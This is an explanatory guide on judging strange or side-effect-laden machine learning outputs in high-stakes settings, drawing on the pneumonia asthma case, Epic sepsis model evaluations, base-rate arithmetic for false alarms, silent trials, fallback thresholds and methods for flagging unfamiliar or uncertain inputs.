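# When to trust a machine learning output that looks strange or recommends an action with side effects

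## What makes a model's output strange or unreasonable to follow

Machine learning models now supply forecasts, diagnoses and proposed actions to people who run power grids, hospital wards, air traffic, industrial plants and military operations. The operator is the person who acts on a model's output and is responsible for the result, such as a grid dispatcher, doctor, controller or analyst. Some outputs are predictions about what is or will be the case (this patient has a 3% chance of dying). Others are recommendations about what to do (treat this patient at home). An anomalous output is a prediction or recommendation that differs from what the data, the physics of the system or experienced operators would lead one to expect, though it may still be right.

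A pneumonia study from the mid-1990s shows how hard it can be to tell a good output from a dangerous one. Several institutions wanted to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The team also tested a less accurate system that produced rules people could read, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

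The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other people with pneumonia. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' scores low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

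The team assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern and knew several ways to remove it, but it couldn't find out what similar patterns they contained. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, the networks might rate pregnancy as protective. So the team chose logistic regression, where it could correct the asthma error by changing one number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 of the patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the first team had missed.

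### Four situations

The asthma score correctly predicted how such patients fare under the usual care, but the action it recommended was harmful. The hospital needed to know how they would fare at home, and the score was useless for that. An operator can also encounter a wrong prediction, a strange prediction that is right, or a wrong output that looks normal.

Harm like that in the asthma example can even improve a model's test results. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.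 The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUC.

The example is hypothetical, but the team supports it with a proof for a simple setting where one yes-or-no feature of the patient guides the decision and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps all patients at least a little and doctors give it only to those with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall once the model is in use. A rising AUC goes with harm if everyone used to get the treatment, and with benefit if no one did. The paper also has an odder result about calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, it has not changed outcomes and so did not help with the decision.

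A plainly wrong prediction is easier to deal with if the operator can see what it describes. In a 2014 demonstration, small deliberate changes to a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with a confidence score of 99%. A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Anyone looking at the photograph can dismiss both the label and the score.

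One model's forecast for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 was strange but correct. While the storm was still a weak tropical depression, forecasts from conventional models varied between a weak strike on Haiti and a stronger storm heading for Jamaica. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the company's model gave an 80% chance of a landfall in Jamaica at Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, five days ahead. No one had successfully predicted a storm that strong from such a low wind speed before. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center still had reason to take the forecast seriously, because they had spent months checking the model and could compare its output with physics-based models and with satellite and aircraft observations.

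Google DeepMind has an interest in telling this story, but Wallace Hogsett of the hurricane centre confirms in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the AI models' forecasts converged early on the likely track and intensity. He also warns against judging a tool by one storm and says conventional models did better on others. A clearer example comes from the game of Go. In 2016 professional commentators thought a move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake, and Google DeepMind (2026) recounts that the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later. An operator who rejects every strange output will also reject useful ones like these.

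A wrong output that looks normal is the hardest to catch, because nothing about it prompts anyone to check. Generative models, which produce whole images, texts or weather maps instead of a single score, are especially prone to such errors. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) explains that these models often capture local patterns more faithfully than long-range ones, so each part looks right while the whole is wrong. In medical imaging, generative networks have added a fracture-like line to an image of an unbroken bone. A generated weather map could combine a temperature and a pressure that are each unremarkable but physically impossible together, and forecasters cannot build a test for every such combination.

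Many people can see that advice to put glue on pizza is absurd, but *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) points out how easily they trust false outputs that appear alongside accurate ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking or to miss problems it has not flagged, makes this worse. Operators also get little practice in doubting a model that is usually right.

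### How models learn, and where the trouble comes from

Training a model takes a large set of past cases and an objective, a numerical score for how well the model's outputs match what its designers want. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. AI weather models, for example, learn from decades of records how pressure, wind and temperature go together, and they project those relationships forward. Conventional weather models instead solve the equations of the atmosphere. The National Weather Service values having both because the two methods make different types of errors. Ordinary training keeps a pattern if it improves the score, without establishing why the pattern holds.

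Misleading correlations can arise when a dataset leaves out a relevant fact. The later pneumonia dataset had 46 features for each patient, but admission to intensive care was not among them, so asthma served as a proxy for it. The prediction is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients the same way, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to change their treatment.

Faulty inputs can be just as hard to notice. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the pneumonia patients, because staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, the range that covers nearly every healthy adult. If a hospital started entering true readings of 75 or 80, the model would receive values that were absent from its training data. Some patients also had no result for a blood test of kidney function, which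 lowered their predicted risk, apparently because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look well. A very sick patient whose blood sample was late would have received a risk score that was too low but looked ordinary.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. New equipment, a different hospital or an unusual season can cause it, and so can the model itself, once people act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that reserves an artificial-lung treatment for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The rule might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the treatment improved enough to save them, no one would find out, because none of them would be receiving it. Good past results support trust only within a model's operating range,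 the conditions under which people have tested it and found it reliable. People need to know the system to decide whether current conditions fall inside that range. Rathkopf argues that past success in weather forecasting is a reason to expect future success only if the forecaster knows which conditions affect performance and judges them to be similar enough.

The last source of trouble is an incomplete objective. A side effect is a consequence of a recommended action that the model's objective leaves out or undervalues. If a power grid model's objective counted only the overload on one line, the model would rate an action highly for removing that overload even if the action overloaded the next line. The model can make such a recommendation even when its predictions are correct, so checking the predictions will not reveal the problem.

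### Strange errors and the case for reliability

An operator who knows these causes may still wonder why they shouldn't simply follow a model that has been right 99 times in 100. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) compares an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right with a medical AI that gets 990 right. The oncologist finds a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI's output is "ineligible". Reliabilism is the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On a simple reading of that view, the AI's higher accuracy is enough to make its answer the better justified one.

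Rathkopf and Heinrichs disagree, and they use a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys to explain why. A man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes from other pictures and is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. His score is still excellent, but most people would start to wonder whether he knows what a cube is. The paper calls an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Such errors can occur with ordinary photographs as well as with ones that have been deliberately altered. Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute them to a difference in how models and people order the possible answers. For a person, the closest wrong answer to "elephant" is "hippopotamus", while for a model it could be almost anything.

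The argument continues that a success rate is enough for a human expert because everyone already has a fair idea of what human mistakes look like. People lack that background knowledge about models, so a model's error count has to come with an account of the errors' nature and size. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar case about language models in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They write that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge and often come with an admission of ignorance, whereas the models' mistakes were scattered across subjects and made with full confidence. They concede that some of the models' odd behavior is familiar, since rewording a question also changes the answers people give in opinion polls. Their description dates from January 2025, so anyone relying on a newer model would have to check whether it still fits.

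*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) takes the opposing view that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see inside. Reliability is not the same as accuracy, so the evidence for it has to include sound methods, expert competence and scrutiny by a scientific community as well as test scores. As a warning, the paper cites a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUC of 0.954. The result passed several technical checks but gave no one a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face.

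Rathkopf, who co-wrote the strange-error paper, has since moved towards a modified version of this position. *From Hallucination to Reliability* accepts that generative models will always produce some false outputs and argues that we should assess the whole workflow around the model, including the steps that filter its outputs or attach warnings to them. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, sometimes predicts a neat fold where the real protein has no fixed shape. Researchers can still use it because low confidence scores mark those regions, and its developers tested the scores on proteins outside the training data. But building such a workflow takes mature knowledge of the system in question, and may be impossible without it.

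Suppose that the oncologist and the AI make their mistakes independently and that the only possible answers are "eligible" and "ineligible". They will disagree in about 59 cases out of 1,000. The AI is right 99% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time (roughly five in six) in these disagreements, when the operator has to decide which answer to follow. With nothing else to go on, siding with the oncologist makes sense only if the AI's mistakes do more than about five times as much harm as the oncologist's. So the reliabilist is right that a strange answer from a good model should be taken seriously, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that the success rate alone cannot settle the matter, since the decision depends on how harmful the errors are.

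Their further claim, that no one can accurately quantify the justification a model gives, looks too strong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure much of what a success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and scored them separately on consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of their failures. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They deliberately leave severity out of the overall average, because including it could make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Such measurements reduce the problem but don't remove it because, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs observe, no finite set of tests can rule out a worse error on some untried input.

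A strange error may also look normal to the person who receives it. In one of their examples, the model diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis. The mistake is radical, but meningitis is a plausible diagnosis to a doctor who has only the model's answer.

It makes sense to trust a particular output under known conditions, rather than the model as a whole. If a model has a good record within its operating range, its outputs there can be trusted by default. That default may not hold in a particular case if an input is missing, the conditions are unfamiliar, or the proposed action would change the circumstances the prediction depends on. The hurricane centre could rely on the Melissa forecast because it knew the model's record and had independent evidence about that storm. The pneumonia team had an accurate model but no way to tell which patients it was safe for.

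### Who acts, and how fast

How much an operator can do about a doubtful output depends on the procedures around the model. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, GridOptions, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the engineer. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as with a self-driving vehicle under a supervisor's watch. An override is an operator's decision to reject, stop or replace a model's output. It is of little use without a fallback, which is a tested manual or conventional method to use in the model's place. The pneumonia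 team used logistic regression as its fallback.

In a high-tempo setting, such as keeping aircraft apart in air traffic control, people must make decisions within seconds or minutes, often several at once. Colleagues who plan traffic flows up to seven days ahead have ample time to review an automated tool's proposals, but the controller on duty does not. Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify controllers' capacity to monitor the airspace as the main limit on how many aircraft it can hold. A person in the controller's position may have formal authority to approve every action and still be unable to examine any of them properly. That person is then responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight.

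## Setting limits on reliance before the model is used

An air traffic controller with seconds to act on a model's output cannot check how often the model is wrong under the current conditions. The organisation that uses the model has to measure its error rates under each important condition beforehand, and decide the operating range, the fallback, and the threshold at which the fallback takes over.

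One example is a sepsis model used in US hospitals and made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The second version, released in 2022, cannot reliably score patients in their first hour at the hospital unless a blood count result is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this left 30% of sepsis patients at the University of Michigan, and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, without a usable score before the condition set in. The operating range therefore has to mention the blood count, and the hospital needs another way to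 screen patients who are still waiting for one.

Error rates need the same detail, because an average can make a model look more accurate than it is for some groups of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system with nine hospitals. Over 198,494 visits, it had an AUC of 0.89. But about two-thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who went home, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis, and ranking such people below the very sick raises the AUC a lot. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital, the AUC was 0.75. A doctor deciding about an admitted patient should have the 0.75 figure.

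### Testing on past cases

The usual first step is to run the model on old records and compare its outputs with what happened. This takes little work and can cover years of operation in a few days. The result depends heavily on how the testers define the event the model is meant to predict.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model after its release in 2018. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

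In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that doctors are already worried. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, as Wong and colleagues point out. The Michigan team discarded scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides defined sepsis differently, but a hospital that wants early warning needs the stricter definition. A factory would have the same problem if it dated pump failures from the day engineers logged a repair.

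The choice of definition still matters for the second version. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. When they kept only the scores from before a doctor's first order for lactic acid, a blood test that often signals suspicion of sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

A model that does well on one organisation's records may do worse on another's. The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across published tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Old records also show only what happened under the decisions people made at the time, which is why they could not reveal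 the asthma error in the pneumonia models.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a model is used to detect an event that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. It detects 90% of the events and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other cases. Among 100,000 cases, the model will detect 90 of the 100 events. It will also raise 1,998 false alarms, 2% of the remaining 99,900 cases. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, will be real.

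In general, if *p* is the base rate (the share of cases in which the event occurs), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An operator who handles 1,000 cases a day with this model will get about 21 alarms, of which one at most is likely to be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes three and a half hours a day. There is a 41% chance that 20 alarms in a row will all be false, so the operator will often go a whole day without finding a real event. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96% of the time but would miss every event. Few people can keep checking carefully under those conditions, and it would be unfair to blame the resulting lapse on carelessness.

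The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of an event from 0.1% to 4.3%, while silence lowers it to about 0.01%. A 4.3% chance may well justify a quick check of a second instrument, but it would rarely justify shutting down a plant. An organisation can work out before launch which responses that chance justifies and write the procedure accordingly.

Catching more of the events would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 5% even if the model caught every event. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share to 31%, and so would using the same model in a place where the event is ten times as common. A supplier's figure for the share of alarms that are real is therefore of little use to a buyer whose base rate is different. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. With a threshold that caught 82% of them and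 wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, 11% of the flagged visits were real cases, as the formula predicts.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data alongside current practice, but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. Mass General Brigham trained the sepsis model on about 250,000 earlier visits to its own hospitals, then ran it silently for five and a half months before deciding whether to use it. A silent trial can expose inputs that arrive late or not at all, and gives a realistic count of the alarms staff would receive. Because the outputs cannot influence anyone's decisions, they also cannot distort the outcomes used to judge them.

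The way testers count alarms can change their conclusion about a model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently through 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first judged it by one score per stay. For sepsis patients, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But this method counts ten false alarms on one patient as a single alarm, and it ignores early false alarms on patients who develop sepsis later. So the team also checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Only 4% of alerts were real, the same share as in the example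 above, although sepsis is far more common than 1 in 1,000.

Other hospitals have had better hour-by-hour results. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over the same eight hours. The Boston hospitals used Epic's general version without training it on their own patients, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams' methods also differed. Still, the Boston result shows that two ways of counting can give very different results for the same patients. A hospital should count in the way that matches what its nurses will experience, usually a series of separate alerts.

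A silent trial doesn't show how people will respond to the alerts, and it may include too few rare events to measure the detection rate precisely. If an event occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, a trial of 10,000 cases would include about ten. One extra miss would change the measured detection rate by about ten percentage points.

### Testing rare and stressed conditions

Emergencies are scarce in ordinary data, so testers have to create them, for example by simulating a storm that takes out two power lines while a sensor is sending false readings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out a testing sequence for operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, dams and generators. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the guidance with agencies from seven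 countries, including the US. The agencies advise owners to begin on equipment built for testing, then move to more realistic systems, including real hardware, that are still separate from production. A model should go into the working plant only after enough of these tests, and then for further testing.

Such tests can reveal whether a model responds too slowly for the process or recommends a dangerous action when an input fails. They cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate, and the simulator may not accurately reproduce how the equipment behaves under stress. The agencies note that it is hard for plants to collect data on unusual situations that affect safety, and that experienced operators' knowledge is needed to fill the gap.

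Even if a model handles 300 independent simulated emergencies in these tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 300. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 emergencies without a failure.

### Allowing limited use

The next step is to let some operators act on the model's output, perhaps in one ward or for one kind of low-risk decision, while the old method stays available. An organisation can learn only at this stage whether people respond in time and whether the alerts crowd out other work.

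Once a model is in use, it starts to influence the evidence used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits at four health systems just after each had switched to the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Their definition of sepsis required that doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt those orders and help create the case that seemed to confirm it. The team found that sepsis rates had not moved from their historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. An organisation that skips a silent trial before launch may likewise be unable to run one later.

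The new version performed better than the old one, which kept running in the background. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When it caught a case, the typical warning came 2 to 10 hours before sepsis set in. But to catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert threshold at 14, and Emory at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Even at the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

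Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first, which substantially cut the number of alerts in their simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hour-by-hour AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later, real one. Their result comes from one health system and from the version of the model without local training, so it does not prove that silencing fails everywhere. Still, a hospital should test the silencing rule together with the model, because staff will receive only the alerts that the rule lets through.

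None of this shows whether the second version saves lives, which the four-system study was not designed to measure. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Deciding when the fallback takes over

Once the model is in use, an organisation can compare its performance with the test results. CISA and its partners ask plant owners to know the states in which a model fails, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. The plant's existing safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways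 the system can fail and explain how to bypass or replace the model.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves the owner to set the numbers. Its fictional example is a model that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its only limit on erroneous alarms is that they should be "rare", which is too vague for a plant manager to enforce. At the rates in the base-rate example, crews would inspect 22 healthy generators for every failing one they caught, and the owner would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

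An operator can set a workable threshold from the expected error rate, with an allowance for chance. If tests lead the operator to expect 20 false alarms in 1,000 daily cases, chance alone will produce more than 35 on fewer than one day in 1,000, so a count above 35 is good grounds for switching to the fallback while someone investigates. Missed events are harder to track. With one event a day and a 90% detection rate, the model should miss about three a month. If detection dropped to 70%, it would miss about nine, but weeks might pass before anyone could be sure of the change, and some misses might never be discovered. It is therefore safer to have the fallback also take over under conditions that people can see immediately, such as a failed sensor or a load outside the tested range. Automatic methods can help detect less obvious cases.

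The fallback also depends on people who can still carry it out. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training operators to check outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and what they can see and hear, and to know what to do if an output is invalid. Owners should press suppliers to specify when AI features can be switched off and to leave that control with the operator. The agencies also say that large language models, which generate text, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

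### What grid operators have published

Grid operators are at an earlier stage. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes experiments with AI at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and concludes that AI's potential will take time to realise. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a technical brochure the same year on machine learning in grid operation, including its use to reduce data overload and the growing mental load on operators.

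ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) is more specific about the limits. ERCOT, which manages the grid for more than 27 million customers in Texas, expects machine learning to give control-room staff real-time recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments. It says that language models have had little training on power systems, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of the grid. It also considers them less reliable in critical applications because they work by probability and can take in only a limited amount of information at once. It sees them as supporting tools under expert oversight. ERCOT looks to explanation methods to help engineers verify a model's outputs, but CISA and its partners regard the adequacy of these methods for industrial control as an open question. Until that is settled, an explanation should not replace the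 tests described above.

The machine learning tools that ERCOT already uses have narrower jobs. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers, and another flags unusual market prices. A forecasting tool builds up a record quickly because each forecast can be checked within hours or days. A tool that gives advice in emergencies may need years to build up a comparable number of real cases. Its good record on quiet days should not count as evidence that it will work in emergencies, when ERCOT hopes it will help most.

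The grid itself is also changing. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* reports that a working group of NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, published voluntary guidance in May 2026 on data centres and other large new consumers. The guidance covers the strain these sites put on the grid, not AI tools in control rooms. But the sites can change their demand rapidly, drop off suddenly or cause oscillations, and they often behave differently from older industrial consumers. A model trained and tested on records from before they arrived may now be outside its operating range, and its owner would need to repeat the tests before relying on it again.

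## Flagging doubtful predictions automatically

Once an organisation has decided when the fallback takes over, it needs to detect those conditions in individual cases. Software can do much of this in a fraction of a second, before the operator sees the prediction. It can check whether the inputs are valid, whether the case resembles the training data, how uncertain the model is, whether the output breaks a known limit, and whether it conflicts with an independent model or with recent results. The input checks come first because a failed sensor can make the later results meaningless.

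Every check also raises some false alarms. If five independent checks each flag 1% of sound predictions, together they flag about 4.9%. An organisation should therefore set the thresholds for all the checks jointly, taking the operators' workload into account.

### Checking the inputs

The simplest checks confirm that each input is present, recent, in the right unit and physically possible. A reading that hasn't changed for an hour may come from a stuck sensor. A heart rate of zero, which the pneumonia records list for most patients, should be treated as missing.

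Software often replaces a missing value with a typical one from the training data, which lets the model run but hides the gap, and the resulting predictions can be badly wrong. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on patients from that hospital who were left out of training. Eniolade then ran them on 97 patients from a Boston hospital whose records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, and filled the gaps with typical Vellore values. The AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing.

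The disease was also much rarer among the Boston patients, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from the missing inputs. But a simple count of missing values would have been enough to stop all five models before they produced a score.

A false reading within the normal range is harder to catch, and catching it usually requires a second source of information. Where AI changes a plant's control logic, CISA and its partners suggest using readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. They also advise owners to log the model's inputs and outputs. Without the logged inputs, engineers who find a bad prediction can't tell whether the model or a sensor was at fault.

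### Comparing a case with the training data

An input can pass every range check and still be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call such a case out-of-distribution. A common way to detect one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, given how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. Its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

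where *x* is the list of readings, *μ* is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how strongly each pair moves together.

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same transformer have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An engineer standardises the readings so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two standardised readings *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, the formula becomes

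*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Now suppose one sensor reads +1.5 and the other −1.5. Each reading looks ordinary alone, since about 13% of normal readings are at least that far from the average. But the top of the fraction is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55, and dividing by 0.19 gives a squared distance of 45. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99% of pairs have a squared distance below about 9.2, so the software would flag this pair. If both sensors had read +1.5, the squared distance would have been only 2.4. The pair is unusual because the two readings differ by 3, when the difference normally has a standard deviation of about 0.45.

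A 99% cutoff also flags 1% of normal readings, or about 14 a day if the sensors report every minute. Raising the cutoff to 18.4 would reduce that to about one a week and still catch the pair above.

Images have too many pixels for the Mahalanobis distance to work on them directly, so engineers usually apply it to a network's features, the numbers the network computes from an image shortly before it gives an answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach has a basic flaw, because a network learns only the features that help it separate the classes it trains on. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could pick out photographs of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs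 differ from cats.

On larger networks, computing the distance from only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful features differed between kinds of unfamiliar images, and nobody knows in advance which kind will appear. The objection is weaker for a few physical sensors, where the check uses the readings themselves and no network has discarded any information.

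Detectors of unfamiliar inputs had mixed results on models that work with computer code in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026). On classification tasks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, the detectors rejected only 5% to 16% of unfamiliar ones. Random rejection would have caught 5%. One type of shift badly damaged the models' performance, yet no classification detector had an AUC above 0.59 for it. On tasks where the models wrote code, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.99. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

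Detecting a change across a batch of recent cases is easier than judging a single case. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested monitors that compare recent satellite images with earlier ones. Larger batches generally made detection more reliable, though one statistical test did well even with the smallest. The same monitor could do well with one model and worse with another. A monitor that needs a large batch will warn a control room only after operators have acted on many predictions.

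### Confidence scores and calibration

The next check uses the model's own confidence score. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that a neural network typically produces a raw number for each possible answer, then converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The confidence score is the percentage for the chosen answer. It comes from the same calculation as the answer, so it provides no separate information about why the answer might be wrong.

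A score is useful as a probability only if the model is well calibrated. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains on about 90 of every 100 such days (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025). Calibration describes groups of cases and doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one case from another. A hospital model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat first.

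Raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, but engineers can correct them with past results. If answers with a score of 95% were right only 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. Eniolade did this for the kidney models, and the average gap between predicted and actual risk at Vellore fell to about two percentage points or less. In Boston the gap was between 68 and 76 points, because the correction reflected how the models behaved at Vellore.

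A model can be confident and wrong far from its training data for two main reasons. First, its percentages compare only the answers it can give, so a network that distinguishes cats from dogs has to divide 100% between "cat" and "dog" even for a photograph of an airplane. Second, if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, one of those percentages can be very high.

Many models also extend a pattern beyond the data that supported it. Suppose a model uses one standardised vibration reading, *x*, to decide whether a pump is faulty, and its confidence in a fault is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*x*)). All its training readings lay between −2 and 2. Its confidence rises from 88% at a reading of 1 to 99.995% at a reading of 5, even though 5 is far outside the training range and the sensor may have come loose.

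A low score can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that it may mean only that a familiar case is ambiguous, such as a blurred photograph that could show either of two known animals. Software should therefore measure unfamiliarity and uncertainty separately.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) proposes a trust score that does not use the model's confidence. The score is the distance from the new case to the nearest class the model did not choose, divided by the distance to the class it did choose. A score well above 1 means the case is much closer to past examples of the chosen class than to those of any other class. A case far from all the training data gets a score near 1, however confident the model is. The trust score identified correct predictions better than the models' own confidence on data with a low or moderate number of dimensions, but was less dependable on more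 complex data.

### Disagreement among several models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their answers. The models tend to agree where examples are plentiful, because they have all learned from similar ones. With few examples to constrain them, their answers can diverge, so a wide spread suggests that the prediction rests on little evidence.

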